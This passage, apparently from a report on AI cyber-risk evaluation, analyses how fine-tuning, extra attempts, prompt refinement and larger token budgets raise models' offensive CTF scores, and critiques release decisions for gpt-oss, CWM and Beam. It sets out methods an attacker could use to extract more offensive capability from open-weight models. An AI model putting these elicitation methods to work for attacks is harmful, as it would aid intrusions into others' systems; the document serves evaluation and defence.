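The largest model gained the most, and its score rose almost in a straight line as the number of example runs used for training grew from zero to 486, with no sign of levelling off. Cyber-Zero, an earlier project by some of the same researchers, trained the same models on 9,464 artificial runs. Its largest model scored 33.4%, only 1.5 points more than CTF-Dojo's with nearly twenty times as many examples, though the examples also differed in kind.

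OpenAI trained gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful runs and saw no improvement, although a similar method added 9.9 points to another model. The most likely reason is that gpt-oss had already received a lot of agent training.

Part of the difference may also come from the scoring. Zhuo and colleagues report success on a single attempt, while OpenAI counts a CTF task as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a task from 20% to 30% per attempt. Its chance of at least one success in 12 independent attempts rises only from 93% to 99%. A model that becomes more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes solve will therefore improve much more when scored on one attempt than on 12.

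Further training also improved scores in smaller studies. *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model went from solving 10% of challenges to 30%, but this was measured during training and can overstate how well the model would do on new challenges. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised scores on two security benchmarks by 5.8 and 9.7 points. Those benchmarks test analysis, so the gains may not carry over to attacks.

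*MiST* (2026) helps to explain when such training works. It covers an earlier stage, mid-training, in which a model trains on large amounts of material about one subject. Qwen3-8B improved more from reinforcement learning on three security-analysis tasks when it had first been mid-trained on cybersecurity. *MiST* connects this to earlier findings that reinforcement learning works best near the limit of what a model can already do. A model that never succeeds at a task gets no reward to learn from. An attacker who can use more than one stage of training might therefore get further than Wallace and colleagues did with reinforcement learning alone.

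The before-and-after scores here come from models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, apart from gpt-oss. An evaluator can't infer from them how much the strongest open-weight models of late 2026 would gain from further training. Those models start with higher scores, which could mean less room for improvement or, as with the Qwen3 models, larger gains. Evaluators therefore have to train the model they are worried about, since results from other models give only a rough idea.

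### What METR asked OpenAI to change

OpenAI invited outside reviewers to comment on the method before it finished the gpt-oss experiments. One reviewer, METR, read an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trained version of o4-mini, another OpenAI model. METR did not run its own tests, and OpenAI did not ask it whether to publish the weights.

The terms of the review were narrow. A recommendation had to concern better elicitation or additional tests, bear on catastrophic risk and be something OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent:

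- check the robustness of ProtocolQA, a biology test that could decide whether a model counted as High
- train the model on biology data closer to that test
- show how biology and cyber scores change with more computing at test time
- state what the study assumes about the computing, expertise and data of attackers with few resources
- report refusals before and after training, so that readers can tell unwillingness from inability
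- publish clear criteria for rating a model as High

METR considers the first five done and the last partly addressed. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations, but METR's table shows eight, including five of the seven on elicitation and only two of the six on additional tests. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) counts 22 recommendations from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang together, and says OpenAI did not implement three of the urgent ones. It also says the reviews led OpenAI to test stronger scaffolds and report success rates on individual tasks.

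The unresolved recommendation matters most. OpenAI defines High as the level at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, but METR found no published criteria for when test results reach that level. OpenAI described the decision as a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds or the reasons for them, and METR's account mentions none for cyber.

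Without criteria, an outsider can check that a trained gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far either model was from High. METR's review was also limited as an independent check, because METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and submitted its text to OpenAI for approval. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request.

METR also notes a case outside the study's threat model. A biology start-up with more resources than the assumed attacker might retrain the model heavily for its own work and publish the new weights. A security company could do the same, and an attacker who downloaded the weights would not need a seven-figure budget.

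### From "below o3" to "acceptable to release"

OpenAI argues that the trained gpt-oss is below High for cyber risk because it scored no higher than o3 on the tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be well below High. It also argues that a model below High is acceptable to publish if it adds little to what is already available.

The first step is sound for the tests OpenAI ran. The second depends on criteria that nobody outside the company has seen. The third is reasonable if the tests cover the skills that matter and if an attacker could not get much better performance from the model than OpenAI did.

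The stronger support for the third step is that gpt-oss solved none of the five ranges without hints, while Wallace and colleagues expect that a security professional could solve all five. This result doesn't involve o3. A model that fails on easy simulated networks probably lacks skills it would need to attack a real one. But this evidence also has a weakness, because some of the failures came from misreading tool limits or producing malformed commands, which a better scaffold might fix, as Project Naptime's did for GPT-4 Turbo.

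The fourth step has less support for cyber than for biology. In the biology tests, the team compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In the cyber tests, they compared it only with o3. OpenAI controls access to o3 and can monitor its users, so o3's results do not measure what an attacker could already do with a downloaded model. The cyber results therefore support the claim that gpt-oss was not very dangerous, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it was more dangerous than other open-weight models.

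Even in biology, the comparison was uneven because the team did not give the other open models the further training or the tool scaffold that gpt-oss received. It acknowledges that this understates their worst case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival scores 40% as released and would score 55% after training, while the new model scores 45% after training. The new model appears to add 5 points to what open models can already do, when it adds nothing. This error makes the decision whether to release the new model more cautious, but anyone who takes 40% as the level that open models have reached underestimates it by 15 points.

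Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to train every comparison model, which is understandable. Training only the strongest one would have taken much less capacity and corrected most of the error.

When evaluators train neither the new model nor the models they compare it with, the comparison can err in either direction. Training by Zhuo and colleagues widened the gap between Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B from 2 points to 6. The trained 32B model also overtook the untrained DeepSeek-V3, scoring 31.9% against 30.3%. Two models that look equally capable at release may therefore differ a good deal in how capable an attacker could make them with further training.

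### How a relative standard can drift

A comparison with existing models can also let the accepted level of risk rise without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the best open model scores B₀ and each new release may exceed the current best by a small margin, d. After n releases the best model can score

Bₙ = B₀ + n × d

If each release can score up to 3 points higher than the previous one, ten releases could raise the score by 30 points, even though each increase seemed negligible when the developer approved it.

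A developer could avoid this by never releasing a model that scores above the current best. That rule is hard to apply because scores are noisy. Wallace and colleagues say that some of their confidence intervals are several points wide, so a model that is truly 3 points ahead could easily pass as comparable. Also, if one developer releases a much stronger model without testing it, that raises the baseline for every later release.

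Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach High or Critical levels without any clear jump, so they say developers should consider absolute as well as added risk.

The argument for releasing a model anyway is that withholding it prevents only the harm it would have added. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding another protects nobody and deprives defenders of a tool they could have used. This is a good argument about a single release, and it explains why an absolute capability threshold alone could be a poor rule once open models have passed it.

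Comparing a new model with an existing one depends on the existing model being a real substitute. Two models with the same score may differ in how much they cost to run, how easily others can train them and what hardware they need. If a new model matches the old one at a third of the cost, an attacker can afford three attempts instead of one. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success rises from 10% to 27%.

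The reply also doesn't help a defender who needs to know how strong the available models are. If each of ten releases improves slightly on the last, the tenth may add very little, but the defender still has to cope with the combined improvement from all ten. Developers should therefore compare a model's results with a fixed threshold as well as with its rivals' results.

### Code World Model

*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers Code World Model (CWM), Meta's 32-billion-parameter open-weight model for writing and reasoning about code. Meta compared CWM with three open models: gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. All four ran in the same simple agent with two tools and had ten 15-minute attempts at each challenge.

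| Test | CWM | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security knowledge questions (WMDP) | 63.6% | 61.4% | 69.0% | 70.5% |
| Cybench, solved in ten attempts | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Practice machines (Hack The Box), fully compromised | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The same machines, average share of steps completed | 41.0% | 41.9% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
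| Private exploitation tasks | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

Meta concluded that CWM performed at or below the level of comparable open models and posed a moderate cyber risk, which allowed the company to publish it. The scores only loosely support the claim that CWM is comparable to these models. A result of 10 out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate of about 13% to 41%. The models' ranking also changes from test to test. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, did best on the knowledge questions and worst on Cybench.

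The team tested all four models as released. It left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but said it planned to include such training in future. That assumption is hard to defend for an open-weight model, because a user with no expertise can download a version that an expert has changed. Wallace and colleagues had already listed several such versions of other models.

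Refusals may also have affected the results. Meta's team saw gpt-oss-120b give general advice on how to solve a challenge without taking the steps, and called these responses "soft refusals". The team thinks they may partly explain why the model solved none of Cybench's hard tasks. OpenAI had found that the same model never refused its cyber tests. The two teams used different tasks and prompts and may have counted refusals differently, so both findings could be right. But if a comparison model refused tasks it could have solved, its score is too low to show what open models could already do.

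Meta's team also treats the low scores as evidence of the limits of "frontier LLMs" in general, but none of the four models was at the frontier. According to Irregular's figures, the best models had reached 82% on Cybench by November 2025, six months before the date on Meta's report. The results are useful for comparing CWM with three other open models, all from 2025, but they can't support a claim about what AI in general can do.

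### Beam

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, the first open-weight model from the AI company Reflection. Reflection rates Beam's cyber risk as Limited, which means that the model does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders and does not materially expand existing threats "relative to comparable open-weight models".

Reflection gave Beam and other open models 50 private challenges from Irregular. Ten were long attack scenarios and 40 tested single skills. A model could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge. The two strongest models solved 31 of the 50, and the others solved between 6 and 30. Beam did better than every Western open model but worse than the leading open models.

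Beam solved 9 of 14 easy challenges, while most models solved all or nearly all of them. Yet it solved the second-highest number of hard challenges. If skill alone decided the results, Beam should have done better on the easy ones. With so few tasks, this pattern could be chance. It could also come from refusals, because Reflection trained Beam to refuse harmful cyber requests, or from the scaffold, which Reflection had not adapted for security work. Reflection says a stronger scaffold could raise the score materially, but it thinks the drop between medium and hard challenges is too large for that to change the rating.

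Beam's cyber evaluation doesn't include malicious fine-tuning. Training Beam not to refuse would show whether refusals lowered its score on the easy tasks, and training it on CTFs would show how much skill an attacker could add. Reflection also removed collections of exploits and malware from Beam's training data. This may have lowered its score, but others can train the published model on such material. *MiST* suggests that early training on security data could make later training more effective.

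In a separate evaluation by Irregular, Beam solved between 43% and 60% of the tasks in each single-skill category and completed none of the long scenarios. Irregular concluded that Beam "in its tested form" did not materially alter the cyber threat landscape. The qualification is appropriate because attackers can modify the model once they have the weights.

Reflection's definition of its Critical rating could also weaken the standard over time. A model is Critical if it contributes decisively to severe harm in a way that would not have been possible with a released open model or with a frontier model that lacks robust safeguards. Each careless release by another company makes it harder for a later model to count as Critical, even if the later model is just as dangerous.

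The models used for comparison have already changed. In August 2025, OpenAI was judging the risk of gpt-oss-120b as a new model. Meta then used it as one of three comparison models, and Reflection's biology tests use it as one of twelve, alongside much newer models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Reflection advertises that Beam needs three to four times less computing to run than many models of its class. Comparing how many challenges each model solved doesn't capture that saving, which would matter to an attacker who pays for every attempt.

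## How much a fixed model gains from compute and agent design

An attacker can get higher scores from a model without retraining it by allowing more attempts, longer attempts or using a better agent around it. These changes usually take less expertise than training does. Evaluators who leave them out will understate what an attacker could do with the model. It is harder to establish by how much, because the gain varies by model and by test.

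### Why attackers can keep trying

Wei and colleagues argue that cyberattacks suit this kind of improvement because attackers can usually check whether they have succeeded, for example by seeing whether a decrypted message is readable or whether they have access to a system. An attacker who can check easily can make many attempts and stop at the first success. Successful attempts can also serve as training examples. Generating a hundred drafts of a legal argument would be much less useful because there is no such check.

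The gain from repeated attempts also depends on whether the attacker can start again from the same point. They can with a program on their own machine, but not with a login page that locks the account. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt. If the target resets, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. If the owner blocks the attacker after the first failure, the chance stays at 5%.

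Wei and colleagues therefore report pass@k for targets that reset and pass@1 for targets that don't. If a target doesn't reset, an attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, for example by practising on a copy of the target. Attackers have a reason to make the effort, because successful attacks can bring in enough money to pay for a lot of computing.

### Five changes to one agent

Wei and colleagues tested one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct. With 20 rounds per attempt, it had a pass@1 of 0.58 on the 36 InterCode-CTF tasks held back for testing. They then considered an attacker with eight GPU-hours on an Nvidia H100, at a cost of under $36. They chose this small budget to show how much even a little computing can add.

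The attacker could change the agent in five ways. The table shows how many of the 36 tasks the agent failed to solve before and after each change, averaged over repeated runs.

| Change | How it works | Unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Start again from scratch, up to ten attempts in total | 15.1 → 7.0 |
| More rounds | Allow 30 rounds per attempt instead of 10 | 18.7 → 15.1 |
| Prompt refinement | After each failure, have the model write advice for the next attempt, up to ten attempts in total | 16.2 → 6.7 |
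| Self-training | Train the model on its own successful attempts | 16.2 → 16.8 |
| Workflow refinement | Have the model rewrite the agent's procedure | 16.2 → 13.2 |

The default agent's average is given as both 15.1 and 16.2, probably because the two averages cover different sets of runs. Ten plain attempts raised the share of solved tasks from 58% to about 81%. With the full eight GPU-hours, the best change improved on the baseline by more than 40% in relative terms.

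In prompt refinement, the model reads the record of its last failed attempt and writes down one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try, and the agent adds this note to the next prompt. Wei and colleagues rate it as the change with the highest risk potential, but it did only slightly better than plain repetition, so most of the gain came from the extra attempts. After five attempts, prompt refinement left 8.0 tasks unsolved and plain repetition left 8.9. After ten, the figures were 6.7 and 7.0.

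To test self-training, Wei and colleagues had the model attempt 54 other InterCode tasks once each, then trained it on the 33 successful runs. They report that five passes through this small set raised the pass@k score on the test tasks, which they call surprising. But the gain is fragile. By their count of failures, the trained model solved slightly fewer tasks in a single attempt than the untrained one. After ten passes, its answers were less varied, and it got stuck repeating one command twice as often. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time gains little from further attempts, so an attacker who plans to make many attempts could do worse by training too long.

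Workflow refinement produced a clearer gain on single attempts, from about 55% to 63%. The same model wrote each new version of the agent's procedure after seeing earlier versions and their scores on the 54 development tasks. The rewritten procedures eliminated one kind of failure, in which the agent's software could not read the model's output. But scores varied a lot between rewrites, so an attacker would need many test runs to be sure of having picked a better procedure.

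Eight GPU-hours are enough for up to 33 plain attempts of 20 rounds, 15 attempts with prompt refinement or 5 attempts of 50 rounds. Self-training alone uses 7.1 of those hours, including a final test. An attacker with this much compute would therefore do best to use it on attempts if the target resets. If it doesn't, preparing the agent in advance is one of the few options left.

### What one mid-sized model can show

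The study provides good evidence that a test with one attempt and a fixed agent understates what this model can do, but much less evidence about how large the gain would be for another model.

A 40% relative gain raises a pass@1 of 0.58 to about 0.81. A model that starts at 0.95 can gain at most 0.05, or about 5% of its starting score. A weak model that improved from 0.05 to 0.07 would also have a relative gain of 40%, but it would still fail nearly every task.

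Additional attempts also can't help with tasks that a model has no chance of solving. After ten attempts, about seven of the 36 tasks remained unsolved. If every task had a 58% chance of success on each independent attempt, almost none would have remained. The model must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, so repetition helped mainly with those in between. A stronger model might solve some of the remaining seven on its first attempt.

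Results on harder tests support this. When Wei and colleagues raised the limit from 10 rounds to 30, the average number of unsolved tasks fell only from 38.0 to 37.5 out of 40 on Cybench, and from 194.9 to 193.2 out of 200 on NYU CTF Bench. On NYU CTF Bench, the agent ran out of rounds much less often, but it failed instead by producing output that its software could not read or by filling the model's memory.

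Part of that limit came from the agent, because it couldn't shorten its history when the memory filled up. A better agent might have let the same model use the extra rounds. We therefore can't tell from the study whether this model could have done better on the harder tests with a different agent.

Wei and colleagues chose the model for its strong coding ability, and they ruled out help from other models or sources because that would make it unclear whether the risk came from the model or the outside help. The distinction matters for the policies they have in mind. US courts may hold developers responsible for foreseeable changes to their models, and SB-1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered versions of a model that others had fine-tuned within a set computing limit.

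The rule against outside help makes sense for deciding how much responsibility the developer of one model should bear. But real attackers can use any help they find, including what the rule excludes: published solutions, expert advice and training on a stronger model's successful runs. Training on other models' runs helped Qwen3-32B considerably in the CTF-Dojo study, although it barely helped gpt-oss. An attacker could also switch to a stronger model. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they explored only a small part of what attackers could do, so their figure is best read as a lower bound for this one model.

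Their recommendation applies more widely. They ask evaluators to keep raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and to show that it has stopped. Recent frontier models can need a very large number of attempts and rounds to reach that point.

### Budgets of tens of millions of tokens

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported joint work with Irregular on much larger budgets. Each organisation tested frontier models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 rounds. Both organisations' agents could condense their history, so a run did not have to end when the model's context window filled up.

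Earlier models often levelled off quickly, so evaluators had little reason to pay for longer runs. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Older models also improved, but by less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

For comparison, an attempt in Wei and colleagues' default setting could use at most about 2.6 million tokens, even if the model filled its 128,000-token context window in all 20 rounds. Their study tested a quite different range from AISI's, so its finding of almost no gains on the harder suites is compatible with large gains in AISI's study.

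AISI found that success rates rose by about the same number of points each time the budget doubled. Its illustration is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget has grown by a factor of 25, or about 4.6 doublings, so the gain per doubling is

(30 − 5) / log₂(50 / 2) = 25 / 4.64 ≈ 5.4 points

At 2.5 million tokens, the cap AISI used for its shorter tasks, the same line gives a score of about 7%. Treating that score as the model's limit would underestimate its performance at the larger budget by 23 points.

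By the same rule, going from 30% to 50% would take another 3.7 doublings, to about 650 million tokens per attempt. An evaluator can use the rule only near budgets that somebody has tested, because it would give a score of zero at about 1 million tokens and scores above 100% at large enough budgets.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found a similar pattern on cyber ranges. It compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the compute used, and none levelled off within the amounts tested.

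AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the agents, though newer models gained more with the same type of agent. It had enough runs to show the trend but too few to estimate individual success rates precisely. Outsiders can't repeat the tests because the tasks are private.

### Which models gain most

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (June 2026) reports new experiments with six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. It also reanalyses AISI's runs of ten models on 71 CTF tasks and five models on The Last Ones. Each model had five runs per task.

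All ten models were still improving on the CTF tasks when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, while the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had levelled off. The paper suggests that Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it lacked the ability to go further, and Mythos Preview because it had already completed most of the attack.

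A model gains most from more compute when the test is hard but within its reach, and little when the test is far too hard or far too easy. The model that gains most on one test may therefore gain least on another.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) let most models spend up to $2.10 per attempt on Cybench, then calculated what each score would have been if every attempt had stopped at $0.80.

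| Model | Stopped at $0.80 | Full budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 0 |

GPT-5.5 gained little because it had already solved nearly everything. An evaluator who tested only GPT-5.5 could have concluded that a budget of $0.80 was enough for Cybench, but that budget would have missed a quarter of Opus 4.8's successes. We can't tell from DeepSeek V4 Pro's zero gain whether it could benefit from more compute, because its original runs were capped at $0.75. Kassianik and colleagues warn against interpreting the zero as a sign that it can't.

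*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* also separates three ways in which newer models improve: solving tasks that older models could not (reach), solving the same tasks more often (reliability) and solving them with fewer tokens (efficiency). A task counts as within reach if the model solved it in at least two of the five runs, which excludes most lucky successes. On the CTF tasks, newer models improved in all three ways, and the gains in reach and reliability were largest on the harder tasks. Hard tasks tend to need more tokens, so a small token budget hides gains on the tasks where newer models have improved most.

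The way an evaluator divides a budget also affects the score. On its five non-cyber benchmarks, the paper compares spending the whole budget on one long run with splitting it across ten shorter ones. On average, ten short runs did better on all five. On TerminalBench, the closest of the five to an attack task, the success rate rose from 65.7% to 72.0%. Newer models tended to benefit less, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten short runs than with one long one.

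This comparison covers only six models and no cyber tasks, so it is suggestive at best. But it gives another reason not to apply Wei and colleagues' gain to newer models. The model they tested often got stuck, and restarting was a good way to get it unstuck. A model that can detect its own mistakes may recover within a single run, so a longer run would help it more than a fresh start.

More compute doesn't help on every test. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering test, nearly doubling a typical published budget of about 16 million tokens added only 0.3 points. On a medical test, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks larger budgets help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. Wei and colleagues made the same point about attackers, so cyber tests are probably among those where a small budget most understates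 what a model can do.

### How the budget changes the rate of progress

When evaluators use scores to estimate how fast AI is improving, a fixed budget can distort that estimate too. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures progress by the time horizon at an 80% success rate.

Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the time horizon of the strongest models on the CTF tasks tested from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

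Suppose, for example, that a year-old model has a horizon of 15 minutes with the small budget and 30 minutes with the large one. These figures are invented, but AISI's figures for the current frontier are 2 and 14 hours, respectively. With the small budget, the horizon has doubled three times in a year, or once every four months. With the large budget, it has grown by a factor of 28, which is 4.8 doublings, or one every two and a half months. The models and tasks are the same in both cases, but progress looks 60% faster with the large budget because the newer model makes better use of the extra tokens.

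The doubling times themselves are less certain. AISI had previously estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. That estimate shouldn't be divided by 1.6, because the 60% figure applies only to the most recent year of models. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives 67 to 91 days at the small budget and 40 to 50 days at the large one. Those figures don't appear in AISI's text, and they would mean that progress in the last year was much faster than the longer trend even at the small budget.

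AISI explains the effect by comparing tokens with human working time. Across 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, tasks that take people longer also took agents more tokens, even when AISI counted only the cheapest successful run for each task. The relationship is a power law,

tokens ∝ (human time)ᵇ

with b between about 0.7 and 1.0. An hour-long task would therefore need roughly 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. A fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the tasks that separate new models from old ones. On The Last Ones, a 20-hour task for an expert, no model that AISI tested finished the attack with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

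Results vary a lot around this relationship, and AISI has tested it only on cyber and software tasks. A larger budget reveals faster average progress, but AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

### Cost per success

If scores keep rising with the budget, an evaluator needs some rule for when to stop paying. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a measure that can help, the expected cost per success. It is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones, which is the same as

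cost per success = average cost per run / success rate

One of Irregular's challenges involves the incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme. A leading model solved it in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On another, which required moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw, the model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Almost any attacker who can keep trying can afford $224, so a 1.7% success rate offers little reassurance.

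These estimates may be very imprecise. The two rates match one success in 60 runs and one in 24. If each rests on a single success, a second would have roughly halved the estimated cost. The calculation also assumes that the target resets.

AISI suggests calculating the cost per success at several budgets and looking for the lowest point. The cost is very high when the budget is so small that nearly every run fails. It falls as more runs succeed, and then rises again as failing runs use up money without getting any closer to the goal. The following figures are invented:

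| Token budget | Average cost per run | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $1.00 | 1% | $100 |
| 10 million | $1.95 | 5% | $39 |
| 20 million | $3.80 | 12% | $32 |
| 50 million | $8.90 | 17% | $52 |

The rule would select 20 million tokens. That budget is sensible for predicting what an attacker will do if they have many possible targets and want as many successes as possible for the money. The success rate at that budget understates what the model can do, because it is still rising. In this example, raising the budget from 20 to 50 million tokens yields five more successes per 100 runs and costs $102 for each additional success. An attacker who is determined to break into one particular target might gladly pay that.

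An evaluator also has to test at budgets beyond the lowest point to know where it is, so the rule saves little money the first time. It is more useful for later tests of similar models on similar tasks, though a new model may make better use of long runs and reach its lowest point at a larger budget.

Refusals can also distort the cost per solved challenge. In Kassianik and colleagues' main results, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost of any model by this measure, at $0.42, although it solved only 9.4% of the challenges. It refused in 106 of 117 attempts, and refusals cost almost nothing. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol solved 87.2% in a later set of runs, though the researchers caution that other conditions may also have changed. Evaluators should report the success rate and the number of refusals next to the cost.

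The published costs per solved challenge in that study also seem to be about three times too high. One round of 39 attempts, capped at $2.10 each, could cost at most $81.90. Opus 4.8's total was $94.58, so it must cover all three rounds, but the calculation divides it by the average number of challenges solved in one round. The error would affect all the models about equally, so it would not change their order.

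With that corrected, the study shows that extra successes quickly become more expensive. DeepSeek V4 Flash's successes cost about $0.34 each when its attempts stopped at $0.80. The additional successes from the full budget cost about $1.53 each, more than four times as much. The overall average of $0.48 doesn't show this increase.

### Why evaluators keep a common cap

Given all this, it may seem wrong to cap the budget at all, but there are several good reasons to do so.

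At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. That is cheap for one run, but at the average price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 for one model and $35,500 for ten. Irregular's costs ranged from under $1 for its easier challenges to nearly $100 for some of the hardest.

Testing every model under the same cap also keeps evaluators from mistaking the effect of a larger budget for a better model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* therefore recommends comparing model generations across the same wide range of budgets. For the same reason, evaluators who want to continue an old series of results need to keep its cap.

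Small budgets are informative in their own right, because they show what an attacker with little money could do.

If evaluators record when each success happened, one set of long runs also provides the scores for every smaller budget, as in the recalculation at $0.80. This works best when the agent doesn't know its budget, as in that study. An agent that knew it had only $0.80 might skip slow approaches and do better than the recalculated score suggests.

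The unit of the cap also matters. On Cybench, DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per attempt and GPT-5.5 averaged 21, but their total costs were similar. According to Kassianik and colleagues, most models had stopped improving by about 50 calls, while Flash was still solving new challenges after more than 800. A cap of 50 calls would have barely lowered GPT-5.5's score but would have made Flash look much weaker than it was. A dollar cap would treat the two models more equally, but prices change, so the same amount may buy many more tokens in a year.

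AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" for tests meant to show what a model can do. It treats a budget as sufficient only once the model stops solving new tasks as the budget grows. It is also trying to predict the results of long runs from shorter ones, which would make such tests much cheaper. That is still an open problem, and a prediction based on older models could easily be too low if newer ones continue to make better use of the extra tokens.

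## How quickly a tested model goes out of date

A test result goes out of date as the models available to attackers improve. On Zero Energy, a few months separated a model that always failed from one that always succeeded. How long a result remains a fair guide to the threat depends on how fast the strongest models improve and how soon a given attacker can get them.

### Four dates for one capability

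A new capability reaches different people at different times. The dates that matter are when a laboratory first has it internally, when evaluators test it, when the laboratory releases it with safeguards, and when an open-weight model matches it.

OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra by 10 November 2026, when AISI began testing a pre-release version. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* puts the public release about two weeks before AISI published its results on 1 December. OpenAI says the released version has stricter safeguards against higher-risk cyber requests. The NCSC expects open-weight models with comparable cyber skills during 2027.

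| Attacker | When the capability becomes available |
|---|---|
| Someone who steals the weights | At the theft, which can happen any time after the laboratory first has the model |
| A customer who can get around the safeguards | At release |
| A customer who can't get around them | At release for whatever the safeguards allow, otherwise when an open-weight model matches it |
| A group that runs models on its own machines | When an open-weight model matches it |

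The test date gives no attacker anything, but it affects how early defenders can get a warning.

Suppose a laboratory has a model with some offensive cyber capability in January, evaluators test the model in March, the laboratory releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in September. If the safeguards hold and nobody steals the weights, most attackers have to wait until September for the capability. If somebody finds a reliable way around the safeguards in May, those who learn of it have the capability four months earlier. A thief who takes the weights in February has it before anyone outside the laboratory has tested the model. The laboratory may be able to block the method found in May, but it can't get stolen weights back.

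So far, the release date seems to have mattered most for crime. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) finds that most documented criminal activity has used closed-weight models. But the developers of those models can monitor their services and publish what they find, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in June and July 2026. Nobody can monitor a model running on a criminal's own machine in the same way, so documented cases probably understate the use of open-weight models.

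AISI describes the time between a closed model's release and the arrival of an equally capable open model as preparation time for defenders. Defenders can use the closed model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. Only defenders with access to the model can use it this way. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to partners, other organisations could benefit from the partners' fixes but couldn't use the model to check their own systems.

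### How AISI measures the rate of progress

AISI tracks the strongest models by their time horizon on its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness. Each task has an estimate of how long a cyber expert would need. AISI timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

AISI then runs a model on all the tasks and estimates the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, that length was 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks similar to those in the suite. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because some quick tasks are hard for models and some long ones are easy.

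To find the trend, AISI takes the most capable models at each point in time and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then and d is the doubling time in months.

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. In February 2026, its estimate was about 40% shorter, at 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in text before they answer.

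The February figure doesn't depend heavily on any one model. Leaving out any single model gives a doubling time of between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results on software tasks, which test a related but broader skill, imply 4.2 months over the same period. Two separate sets of tasks therefore give similar rates, although both analyses measure difficulty by human working time and include many of the same models.

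Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. On 1 December 2026, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still cited the older figures of eight months and "under five months", though it added that the strongest models since February were improving even faster.

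### What a doubling time means for an old score

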